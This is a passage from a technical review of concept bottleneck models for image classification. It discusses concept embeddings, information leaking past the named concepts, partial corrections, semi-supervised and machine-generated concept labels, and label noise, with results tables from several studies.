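Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, attach the extra capacity to the concepts instead of placing it beside them. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and uses it to mix the two:

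concept vector = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

The final layer takes the mixed vectors as input. For the bird images, each vector has 16 entries, so the layer receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The network computes the vectors separately for each image, so two birds with black wings can have different "present" vectors. These differences can carry information that the labels leave out.

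An intervention changes p. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1, but a user knows that the wings are black. Setting p to 1 replaces a mixture that was 90% "absent" with the pure "present" vector, which still carries extra information. To make the final layer respond to such changes, training also replaces p with the true value for a random 25% of concepts.

The table compares each model's task accuracy with that of a plain network of the same capacity. The hybrid bottleneck is a partial concept bottleneck with as many units in total as the concept embedding model. In the XOR dataset, the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present.

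| Dataset | Plain network | Ordinary bottleneck | Hybrid bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.33% | 51.42% | 99.23% | 99.17% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 73.41% | 72.98% | 70.70% | 77.11% |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 26.80% | 25.07% | 30.24% | 30.63% |

The XOR concepts are complete, but the ordinary bottleneck does no better than chance because its final layer is linear, and no weighted sum of two concepts can represent "exactly one". *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* concludes more generally that a model with a simple final layer may rely on extra capacity even when the concepts are sufficient. So a gain from extra units doesn't prove that concepts were missing. A more flexible final layer might have produced the same gain, though it would be harder to interpret.

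In the face task, eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes, but the model gets labels for only six. If the other two were independent coin flips, predicting the six perfectly would still give only 25% accuracy. The concept embedding model beat the plain network by almost four points on the faces and by a similar amount on the birds. Concept labels seem to have helped even when they were incomplete, although both networks got most of the faces wrong.

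The concept embedding model's accuracy was also almost the same with a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts (76.76%) as with the full set. It compared less favourably with the plain network on Marcou and colleagues' smaller concept sets. The two models tied at 64.77% with 22 bird concepts, and the concept embedding model was slightly behind with nine animal concepts, at 91.87% against 92.50%.

The hybrid bottleneck was just as accurate with 28 bird concepts, at 77.15%. Attaching the extra capacity to named concepts improves how the model responds to corrections, but it doesn't seem to make the model more accurate than simply adding units.

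### When a correction changes nothing

Because unsupervised units stay the same when a user corrects a concept, they can override the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections clearly improved the concept embedding model's accuracy but had little effect on the hybrid bottleneck's. Adding random corrections during training didn't bring the hybrid up to the same level.

The number of extra units also matters. Marcou and colleagues compared 20 with 500 extra units alongside 22 bird concepts. Correcting concepts still raised accuracy with 20 extra units, but hardly changed it with 500, however many concepts they corrected. Both versions had a sparsity penalty, which encourages each unit to depend directly on only a few others, so sparsity of this kind did not prevent the problem with 500 units.

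Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to add a second task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected every concept:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × task loss with all concepts corrected

The hypothesis is that a model given the true concepts will use its extra units only to supply what is missing, because encoding the concepts again would be unnecessary and neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions. The results are encouraging. A hybrid bottleneck with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra units reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independent bottleneck without extra units. It responded strongly to corrections, and its concept predictions were almost as good, with an average AUROC of 93.65% against 93.90%.

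The same principle may explain an earlier success. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no units to a hard bottleneck, and corrections remained about as effective as with the full concept set, except when the model had only one or two groups of bird concepts. Their training procedure gives the final layer the true concept values from the start, so it already includes something close to Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss. Based on the reported times, the full method took more than five times as long to train on the birds as an ordinary bottleneck, partly because it also predicts the concepts one after another.

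### Correcting some concepts but not others

Users will rarely check every concept, but a loss that considers only fully corrected concepts does not account for partial corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting only a few concepts can make the prediction worse.

Suppose a network often misses black wings in backlit photographs, and one of its extra units detects backlighting. The final layer may compensate by learning that "no black wings, backlit" usually means a crow. If a user then corrects the wing prediction, the layer receives "black wings, backlit", a combination that was rare in training, and its answer may get worse.

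Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for leakage to be "benign", meaning that it preserves both accuracy and the effect of corrections:

- *Sufficiency.* The extra units contain all the information about the label that the image has and the concepts lack.
- *Localisation.* What a concept contributes to predicting the label sits in the part of the model that an intervention changes.

He presented these as necessary conditions and noted that the final layer must also use the information properly. Verghese and colleagues proved that the conditions are not enough. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, a correction can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

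To see how common the problem is, they trained hybrid bottlenecks on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the task loss rose above its starting value at any point. They compared Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone with a version that adds a monotonic loss, which penalises any increase in task loss when one more concept is corrected.

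| Training | Task accuracy | Harmful orders | Largest rise in task loss (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with all concepts corrected | 78.21% | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| The same, plus monotonic loss | 78.11% | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

A hybrid bottleneck with neither loss had an accuracy of 77.94%, so the protection did not reduce task accuracy. It did make concept predictions slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.141. About half of the correction orders still contained a harmful step, but the harm was tiny. Harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the task unexplained, so partial corrections are riskiest in the models that most need extra units.

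Marcou and colleagues tackle the same mismatch by updating the extra units whenever a user corrects a concept. For each image, their model predicts how the logits of all the units vary together, as a multivariate normal distribution. The standard formula for such distributions then gives the update. For one concept and one extra unit, it is

change in extra unit = (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in concept

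Suppose a correction moves the logit for "black wings" from −1 to 3. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, the extra unit's logit rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

This design also includes a loss for fully corrected concepts. With 20 extra units, it reached 68.20% on the 22-concept bird task, 3.4 points above the plain network, and 91.77% on the nine-concept animal task, 0.7 points below it. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts gets 84.91%, so the model was combining them with other information from the photograph.

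The update isn't enough by itself, though. The 500-unit version that didn't respond to corrections used the same update and lacked only the extra loss. With that loss, the models with 20 and 500 extra units responded almost equally well. Marcou and colleagues also note that the update has little effect if the model learns only weak covariances between concepts and extra units. Forcing the extra units to be independent of the concepts would keep them from duplicating the concepts, but a correction could then no longer update them.

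### How much of the prediction do the concepts explain?

Even a model that responds well to corrections gives only a partial explanation if its extra units influence the answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* measures this influence with the sidechannel independence score. This score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer after its extra units are replaced with something unrelated to the input, such as an average over the training data. A score of 60% means that the replacement changes 40% of the answers. With 1,000 test images, the paper's bound gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 64% around that score, wider than the 58% to 62% the paper states.

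The ceiling sets a minimum for the score. If a model is right on 96% of images with the extra path and can be right on at most 90% without it, switching off the path must change at least 6% of its answers. By the same reasoning, if the nine concepts alone can't support more than about 76.20% accuracy, at least 15 percentage points of the 91.77% accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' animal model come from information outside those concepts.

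The paper also turns the score into a penalty on differences between the predictions with and without the extra path. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the path, and adding the penalty made models more interpretable and more responsive to corrections. But if the concepts are incomplete, a penalty strong enough to make the two predictions always agree also limits the model's accuracy to what the concepts can support.

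Havasi and colleagues let the user choose between two modes at prediction time. The full mode uses the values of the unlabelled units computed from the image. The restricted mode replaces those values with estimates that a small network makes from the concepts alone, so the prediction depends only on the concepts. In their experiments, the restricted mode was about as accurate as a hard bottleneck without the extra units, while the full mode matched a jointly trained bottleneck. A hospital could therefore use the full mode when accuracy matters most and the restricted mode when staff need to see every factor behind a prediction.

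Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is usually better. When the concept set is incomplete, a strict bottleneck also leaves out part of what determines the true label, and is much less accurate. He compared the five largest weights for each species in his 500-unit model with those in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points. When the model was trained without the loss for corrected concepts, only 2.01 matched.

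This shows that the named concepts have similar individual importance in the model, but 500 small weights can add up to a large influence, and the 26-point accuracy gap between the two models suggests that they do. A strict bottleneck is less accurate, but a user who sees its concept values knows everything that went into the answer, if the values don't leak other information. The hybrid model can give different answers for the same list of concepts, and the user can't see why.

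## How many concept labels are needed, and can a machine supply them?

Labelling every concept on every image is often the most expensive part of concept supervision. On three medical datasets, concept labels for 40% of the images gave nearly the same task accuracy as labels for all of them. With labels for 10%, accuracy fell by 0 to about 12 percentage points across seven datasets. Machine-made labels can replace human labelling entirely, and the resulting bottlenecks are often within a few points of an unrestricted network's accuracy. That accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are right, though, because bottlenecks with meaningless concepts can also be accurate.

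### Training when most labels are missing

The simplest approach is to leave the missing labels out of the concept loss. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, mark each image–concept pair as 1 (present), 0 (absent) or −1 (not annotated). They then average the cross-entropy over the annotated pairs only:

concept loss = (sum of cross-entropy over annotated pairs) / (number of annotated pairs)

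If an image has labels for three of 100 concepts, only those three contribute to the concept loss. Recording the missing labels as 0 would teach the network that the other 97 concepts are absent.

Masking gets no concept information from unlabelled images. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give these images estimated concept labels, called pseudo-labels. For each unlabelled image, they find the labelled images with the most similar features and average their concept labels, giving closer images more weight. Suppose the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights are proportional to the inverse distances, 10, 5 and 2.5, which gives 57%, 29% and 14%. If only the first and third show birds with black wings, the pseudo-label for "black wings" is 0.71.

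A network trained on such estimates may link a concept to the wrong part of the image. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a second pseudo-label from image regions. Their model is based on the concept embedding model, so each concept has a vector, and they compare that vector with the features at every position in the image. This produces a heatmap of similarities. If its average exceeds a threshold, the second pseudo-label is "present". An alignment loss penalises disagreement between the two pseudo-labels:

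total loss = task loss + λ₁ × concept loss on labelled images + λ₂ × alignment loss on unlabelled images

### Accuracy with a tenth of the labels

Hu and colleagues kept the task label for every training image but the concept labels for only 10%, or three photographs per species for the birds. The table gives task accuracy followed by concept accuracy. The plain bottleneck in the last column used the nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels without the alignment loss.

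| Dataset | Concept embedding model, all labels | Semi-supervised model, 10% | Plain bottleneck, all labels | Plain bottleneck, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% / 96.4% | 67.7% / 90.9% | 67.3% / 94.0% | 9.8% / 85.0% |
| Animals | 87.0% / 95.9% | 89.8% / 96.5% | 88.7% / 96.5% | 91.0% / 80.5% |
| White blood cells | 99.7% / 95.3% | 99.7% / 94.0% | 99.7% / 94.2% | 99.3% / 85.5% |
| Skin lesions | 75.9% / 77.2% | 70.1% / 73.7% | 75.4% / 74.3% | 55.7% / 68.8% |

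Hu and colleagues report an average task-accuracy loss of 3.93 points against the best fully labelled model, but that average includes a 12-point loss on the birds.

Whether task or concept accuracy falls more depends on the architecture and the task. The plain bottleneck got 85% of the bird concepts right but only about 10% of the species, since it has to tell 200 species apart using concept scores alone. On the animals, its concept accuracy fell by 16 points while its task accuracy rose. Its concept scores probably encoded the animal's identity in ways that had little to do with the named concepts.

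Removing parts of the semi-supervised model gave a similar result. Without the region-based pseudo-labels, concept accuracy on blood cells fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 99.6%. On the birds, removing the nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels barely changed either accuracy.

The bird dataset is an odd test of label scarcity if all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, as in most work that uses it. Every photograph has a species label, so concept labels for one photograph per species would be enough to label the rest, without searching for similar images.

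### Which accuracy falls first on medical images?

Medical images are a better test, because two patients with the same diagnosis can have different visible signs. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, adapted the semi-supervised approach to them. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two items, while an edge in a hypergraph can join several. Their model, HyperCBM, uses two hypergraphs:

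- The first joins concepts whose vectors are similar in a given image and passes information between them before the model makes its diagnosis.
- The second joins similar positions within an image, which produces the features for the nearest-neighbour search. The search also uses an encoder that the researchers update after every pass through the training data, whereas Hu and colleagues' search relied on features learned from ImageNet.

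Yang and colleagues tested it on 671 ultrasound scans of the placenta with 45 concepts, 254 breast ultrasound images with 7, and 3,205 skin images with 22. They compared it with a ResNet trained without concepts.

| Images | Concept labels | Task accuracy | Task AUROC | Concept accuracy | Concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta | 10% | 76.9% | 0.884 | 81.6% | 0.644 |
| | 40% | 78.8% | 0.905 | 84.2% | 0.682 |
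| | 100% | 79.9% | 0.925 | 84.9% | 0.715 |
| | none (baseline) | 78.2% | 0.911 | – | – |
| Breast | 10% | 65.5% | 0.703 | 72.5% | 0.567 |
| | 40% | 75.3% | 0.801 | 76.3% | 0.619 |
| | 100% | 74.1% | 0.806 | 78.9% | 0.641 |
| | none (baseline) | 74.1% | 0.805 | – | – |
| Skin | 10% | 74.0% | 0.705 | 88.3% | 0.546 |
| | 40% | 75.9% | 0.753 | 89.9% | 0.601 |
| | 100% | 77.5% | 0.799 | 90.4% | 0.623 |
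| | none (baseline) | 77.9% | 0.776 | – | – |

In the two accuracy columns, neither the concept predictions nor the diagnoses consistently decline first. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, is more informative because the many absent concepts inflate concept accuracy, and by AUROC the concept predictions deteriorate first. With 40% of the labels, the concept predictions lost 15% to 18% of their advantage over chance, while the diagnoses lost 2% to 15%. With 10% of the labels, the concept predictions lost between a third and almost two thirds of that advantage, and the diagnoses lost between a tenth and a third.

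The concept predictions were also poor even with every label available. On the skin images, a concept accuracy of 90.4% corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.623. The model still diagnosed about as well as the baseline, so it probably didn't need accurate concepts.

Small differences in task accuracy mean little here. The breast test set has about 51 images, so one image changes accuracy by about two points, and the standard deviation across runs with 10% of the labels was seven points. Yang and colleagues also retrained Hu and colleagues' model on the placenta scans. That model's task accuracy was 73.8% with 10% of the labels and 76.4% with 40%, about two to three points below HyperCBM's.

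### Concepts written by a language model

Tapli and colleagues mostly relied on a language model to propose concepts and a vision-language model to label the images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe another version of this approach, called PS-CBM:

1. GPT-4o receives the name of a class and a few varied example images, and lists visible features such as "two wings".
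2. The vision-language model CLIP scores each phrase against each image, and the method drops phrases that match their own class poorly.
3. If two phrases have almost identical scores across the images, the method merges them and assigns the result to both sets of classes. It also limits how many concepts can belong to only one class.
4. An image gets the label "present" if its class is on the concept's list and its CLIP score exceeds 0.20.

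A concept layer and a sparse final layer on top of a frozen backbone then learn from these labels. Across 11 datasets, PS-CBM averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts. The black-box reference, a linear classifier on the same backbone's features, averaged about 76.3%, and PS-CBM beat it on every dataset.

It is odd for a bottleneck to beat this reference, because if the concept layer is linear, as the description suggests, the reference classifier could have learned the same map from features to classes. In that case, the gain must come from how PS-CBM was trained. One likely source is the image labels, which came from a larger CLIP model than the one used as the backbone and so passed on some of what the larger model had learned.

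Step 4 may also have helped by letting some concepts stand in for class labels, which would be less welcome. The labelling uses the correct class, so a concept assigned only to sparrows can be marked "present" only in photographs of sparrows. Learning to predict that concept is then close to learning to predict "sparrow", whatever the phrase means. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one exclusive concept per class instead of none. They see this as evidence that a few class-specific concepts are useful, but we would also expect it if those concepts were standing in for the class labels.

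### Naming what a network has already learned

A language model may propose concepts that aren't visible in the images. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch". Their method, M-CBM, takes concepts from a trained black-box network instead.

The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the network's features. This tool rewrites the features as a larger or smaller set of units, very few of which are active for any one image. Its loss is

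(difference between the original and reconstructed features)² + λ × (sum of the unit activations)

The second term pushes most activations to zero. For the birds, the autoencoder had 512 units, of which about eight were active per image. Ideally each unit responds to one recognisable property. De Santis and colleagues then discarded the units that were almost never active and continued as follows:

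- *Naming.* GPT-4.1 saw ten images that strongly activated a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that didn't. It described what the first ten had in common, without using class names.
- *Annotation.* A name is only a guess about what a unit detects, so GPT-4.1 next checked up to about 1,000 images per concept for the named property. It saw 25 at a time in a grid, next to a reference grid of images that activated the unit.
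- *Training.* A new concept layer learned from these labels with the masked loss above, and a sparse linear layer learned to predict the class from the concept scores.

On ImageNet, 1,000 images per concept is less than 0.1% of the collection, so almost every entry in the label table is −1. Annotation cost about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for ImageNet.

The next table compares M-CBM with its black-box network. De Santis and colleagues adjusted the final layer until an average of about five concepts accounted for 95% of a class's score. For example, if the concepts contribute 4, 2, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a score, the first four are needed to reach 95%. The open model in the last row is InternVL3.5, which replaced GPT-4.1 for both naming and annotation.

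| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% (278 concepts) | 72.8% (73) | 72.2% (2,648) |
| Label-free CBM (language-model concepts) | 58.1% (208) | 61.4% (35) | 62.2% (4,523) |
| M-CBM with an open model | 71.4% (195) | 67.3% (38) | 56.8% (1,768) |

M-CBM is three to seven points less accurate than the black box. The quality of the machine labels is harder to judge. When GPT-4.1 annotated the standard bird attributes in grids of photographs, it agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time with reference images and 65.9% without them. Agreement rose to 74.0% when it was shown one photograph at a time, but doing this for ImageNet would have cost $9,250. Some of the disagreements are human mistakes, because the human labels are also unreliable.

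The open model's results suggest that task accuracy is a poor guide to label quality on the bird dataset. With its labels, the average AUROC for bird concepts fell from 0.900 to 0.745, but task accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. On ImageNet, task accuracy fell by 15 points. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may protect accuracy on the smaller datasets, where a model needs less information to separate the classes.

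### Random words and the number of concepts

Tapli and colleagues' linear bottlenecks stayed accurate even when the concepts were random strings, and a large enough set of concepts can make this possible. Suppose a backbone produces 512 features and each concept score is a different weighted sum of them. With 512 independent sums, a final layer can recover the original features, just as 512 equations determine 512 unknowns, and so match any linear classifier on those features. According to studies that De Santis and colleagues cite, about half as many concepts as features can be enough in practice. Their 278 bird concepts are more than half of 512, and their 2,648 ImageNet concepts outnumber the 2,048 features of the ImageNet backbone.

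This is why they compared models at the same number of concepts per prediction. They also tested the problem directly by replacing every bird concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and annotating the images again. There were three main results:

- *Labels restricted by class.* VLG-CBM, an earlier method, annotates a concept only on images of the classes it belongs to. With random phrases, it nearly matched the black box using only one or two concepts per prediction.
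- *The same method without the restriction.* Accuracy dropped for both real and random phrases. The real ones did slightly better when the model could use only a few concepts.
- *M-CBM.* Real concepts were clearly better at three to five concepts per prediction. At ten or more, random phrases did about as well.

The first result is a reason for caution about PS-CBM, whose labels also depend on the class. Limiting the number of concepts per prediction would not have exposed the problem in VLG-CBM. De Santis and colleagues found that random phrases gave accuracy far above chance even with a tight limit.

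Zhao and colleagues instead penalise the total number of concepts, m. For l classes, they take k as log₂ l rounded up, the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the classes, and define

concept-efficient accuracy = accuracy / (logₖ m)^0.25

With 200 classes, k is 8. A model with 70% accuracy then scores 53.2% if it has 512 concepts and 49.5% if it has 4,096. Using eight times as many concepts lowers the score by less than four points, so a small gain in raw accuracy can outweigh the penalty for a much longer list. PS-CBM, however, did well on both accuracy and number of concepts. The most accurate competitor, DN-CBM, averaged 77.3% accuracy with 8,192 concepts.

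### How few concepts are enough?

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) builds a bottleneck from a pool of 8,192 sparse-autoencoder units, using only those that help it match a black-box teacher. Each round finds the images where the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and then the parts of those images that influenced the teacher but not the bottleneck. Among the units active in those parts, the method adds the one that best explains the remaining difference. It stops when the gap is small enough or adding units no longer helps.

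The table shows how many concepts it kept and how its accuracy compared with the teacher's. The last two columns are for a version that picked units at random.

| Images | Concepts kept | Difference from teacher, points | Concepts, random choice | Difference from teacher, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (Imagenette) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
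| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, random units came within 1.5 points of the teacher, and careful selection mainly shortened the list, often by more than half. On the skin lesions, careful selection made a large difference to accuracy. The method also worked on text, where it used about 94 concepts and came within 0.2 points of the teacher at sorting news articles by topic.

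AnyBottle names its concepts only after training, so the names don't affect accuracy. One unit from Imagenette was named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" but also responded to what look like chainsaw handles. A shorter list at least makes it practical for a person to check every name.

### What wrong labels do to accuracy

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of label noise by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability.

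| Labels flipped | Birds: task accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy | Animals: task accuracy | Animals: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

Even 10% noise lowered task accuracy on the birds by 16.6 points. Wrong species labels did much less damage than wrong concept labels.

Because most concepts are rare, random flips make a larger share of "present" labels wrong than the flip rate. If a concept is present in 10% of images and 20% of its labels flip, 8% of the images have a correct "present" label and 18% have a false one, so about 69% of the "present" labels are wrong. This may be why the damage was uneven. With 20% noise, accuracy fell to 66% on the most affected concepts, roughly a quarter of the total, and stayed at 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the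 five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this most affected group.

Human mistakes follow a different pattern, but they can also lower accuracy, and they probably contributed to the 14-point drop that Saralajew and colleagues found with per-photograph bird labels.

Changes to training help somewhat. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised accuracy on bird images from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% label noise, and from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels. Much of the benefit is therefore not specific to noise.

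*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* points out that ordinary training creates wrong labels, because it usually crops images at random and a crop can remove a bird's tail while the label still describes it. The paper proposes a loss that makes smaller updates. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the usual loss moves the concept's score towards that label in proportion to 1 − p. Under simplifying assumptions, the new loss moves it in proportion to (1 − p)². This halves the update at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.1, where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, the update falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so a mistaken label can still do harm. The new loss nevertheless outperformed the usual one on three datasets, with and without added noise.

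Machine labels may contain a kind of error that these experiments don't capture. GPT-4.1's labels differed from the human bird labels more often than labels with Park and colleagues' 20% noise would, yet M-CBM, with GPT-4.1's labels for its own concepts, stayed within three points of its black box's accuracy. This is probably because a vision model's mistakes are consistent. If it labels every rufous belly "red", a network can learn that rule and use it to identify species. The error then changes the concept's meaning more than it reduces the prediction's accuracy.

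## Does preserved accuracy show that the model uses its concepts?

Preserved accuracy does not show that the model uses its concepts. A bottleneck can stay accurate by encoding information about the label in its concept scores, or by predicting a concept from unrelated parts of the image. On the bird photographs, classifiers that receive the human concept labels for each image identify at most 37.5% of the species correctly, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Noisy labels explain only part of that gap.

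### How a beak score comes to carry the species

Suppose curlews and whimbrels both have curved beaks and share every other labelled concept. Early in joint training, the network gives both a score of 0.93 for "curved beak". The final layer cannot distinguish them, so it gives each species a probability of 0.5, and the task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per photograph.

Suppose the final layer happens to weight the beak score slightly more for curlews. Raising the score for curlews and lowering it for whimbrels then reduces the task loss, so the gradient through the concept unit pushes the scores apart. The final layer learns to rely on the difference, which makes the push stronger.

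The concept loss does little to stop this. If whimbrels end up with a score of 0.87, their concept loss rises from 0.07 to 0.14. With a loss weight of 0.01, this increase adds less than 0.001 to the total loss, while the task loss can fall by almost 0.69. Concept accuracy doesn't change, because both scores still count as "present".

The final layer has to amplify the difference to use it. If it reads probabilities, here 0.93 and 0.87, its weights for curlews and whimbrels must differ by about 100 to give the correct species a 95% probability. A difference of about 9 is enough if it reads logits, where the same scores are 2.59 and 1.90. This may be one reason why Koh and colleagues' bird model made fewer mistakes with logits.

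The code can also involve several concepts. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, a network scores "fur" slightly above "tail" when it recognises a cat, and "tail" slightly above "fur" when it recognises a dog. Both animals have both features, but the order of the two scores shows which animal the network recognised. Someone reading the scores can't tell whether a number reflects the animal's fur or its species.

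### Leakage without joint training

Leakage is easy to explain under joint training, but researchers soon found it in models trained in separate stages too. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained another network to predict from the two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were absent from every image, so the true concept values would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69% using the scores.

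A concept score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. In this case, both scores tracked the main direction of variation among the images, which by itself predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random boundaries also captured much of the variation, and using more of these concepts leaked more information.

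Adding an unsupervised unit did not stop the labelled units from carrying information beyond their own concepts. In a synthetic task, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the concept labels covered only two of them. The true values of those two give an AUROC of 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck with two units reached 0.999, so its units must have carried information about the third. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free unit for the missing quantity, it didn't reliably represent that quantity, and the labelled units still carried extra information. Removing correlations between concept representations also failed, because two representations can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

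In a more practical demonstration, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained bottlenecks on knee x-rays with only one of the ten radiological concepts and compared each with an "oracle" that predicted severity from the true value of that concept. The oracles' errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a bottleneck with all ten concepts. The single number labelled as one finding evidently encoded most of the information the network had extracted about the knee.

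Margeloiu and colleagues describe sequential training as performing much like the oracle. In their results, it did slightly better than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 grades, which fits the digit experiment. But the single-concept test probably exaggerates leakage in the full knee model. The researchers kept the loss weight at 1, so using one concept instead of ten gave the concept loss about a tenth of its usual influence. With all ten concepts, the oracle's error was 0.16, far below the bottleneck's 0.42, so the full model's accuracy doesn't require leakage.

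### Putting a number on leakage

Researchers usually measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks task information if its predicted score tells you more about the label than its true value does:

task leakage for concept i = I(predicted concept i; label) − I(true concept i; label)

Curlews and whimbrels both have curved beaks, so the true value of "curved beak" can't distinguish them. But if a model always scores the concept 0.93 for one species and 0.87 for the other, the score is enough to tell them apart, which amounts to one full bit of information when the two species are equally common.

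Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores based on this idea. The concepts-task leakage score covers information about the label, and the interconcept leakage score covers extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four models trained on discovered concepts, with one training run each:

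| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has an almost perfect leakage score only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. It also can't detect a network that predicts "brown tail" correctly by looking at the bird's head, since the concept score would still match the true value.

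### What the bird labels can support

The most thorough check of these problems on the bird dataset is an October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues. To measure how well the concepts alone predict the species, they first gave classifiers the original per-photograph labels for the 112 standard concepts, without the images. A small neural network did best, at 37.5% accuracy, and linear and tree-based classifiers came close. Keeping only the most confident labels made the results considerably worse.

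They left out the class-level labels because each species has its own list of 112 values, which a classifier could simply look up.

The same property undermines concept accuracy as evidence. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match the class-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, but the audited bottlenecks score about 95%. To score that high, a model has to predict what is typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show it. Some of the 13-point difference may be harmless, because the majority vote also removed workers' mistakes. But in nearly two thirds of the disagreements between the workers and the class-level labels, a worker marked a concept as present and the vote removed it, as can happen with the less common plumage of a species.

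A network that sees the image can legitimately exceed 37.5% accuracy, because one untrained worker labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't record how red a belly is. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough range, and say that accuracy above 70% needs an explanation but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Bottlenecks that also learned from per-photograph labels are a fairer comparison, and their accuracy was 58.2%. Even when the researchers converted the predicted scores to yes or no, a new classifier could identify 52.1% of the birds from those answers. So the predicted concepts contain more information about the species than the human labels do. I would expect noise alone to cause some of this difference, because a network averages over many workers' mistakes, but we would also see it if the network recognised the species and filled in the concepts to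 match.

### Can the displayed scores reproduce the prediction?

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether models rely on information they don't display. They froze each model, trained a new linear classifier on its displayed concept scores alone, and compared the classifier's accuracy with the model's. If the classifier is much less accurate, something other than the displayed scores is probably influencing the model's predictions.

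| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From displayed scores | From scores rounded to yes or no | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Concept embedding model | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

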